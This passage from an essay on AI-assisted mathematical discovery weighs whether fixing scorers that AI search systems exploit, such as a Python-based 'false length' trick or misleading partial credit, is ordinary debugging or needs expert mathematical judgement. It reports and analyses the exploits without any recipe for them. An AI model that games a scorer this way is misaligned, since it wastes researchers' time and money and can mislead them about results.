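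### Ordinary debugging or expert judgement?

You could see all this as ordinary debugging. Programmers often find and fix tests that pass for the wrong reason. According to *math discovery at scale*, the team could adapt many of its prompts and scorers to similar problems, so it doesn't have to redo each repair from scratch. Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem usually took at most a few hours. If the final result is something like a cap set, an exact check will expose a fake, so an exploit wastes time and money but doesn't lead to a false theorem.

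This view is mostly right about exploits that depend on Python. A programmer who knows no geometry could fix the false length, and everyone who later used the repaired interface would benefit.

It is less convincing when the repair requires a mathematical decision. Somebody had to judge how heavily to penalise a missed edge, whether a ranking function may use exceptional divisors, and which singularities make a fair test. Even a bug-free scorer can be built on bad decisions about these things. In Bérczi's project, the conjectures cover infinitely many singularities, so no exact check at the end could make up for a bad decision.

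The user study may also make the work look easier than it would be for most people, because its participants were experts on their own problems and could message the developers when something went wrong. In the exchange about hyperplanes, a developer worked out why the search had stalled, and the mathematician saw why partial credit might mislead it.
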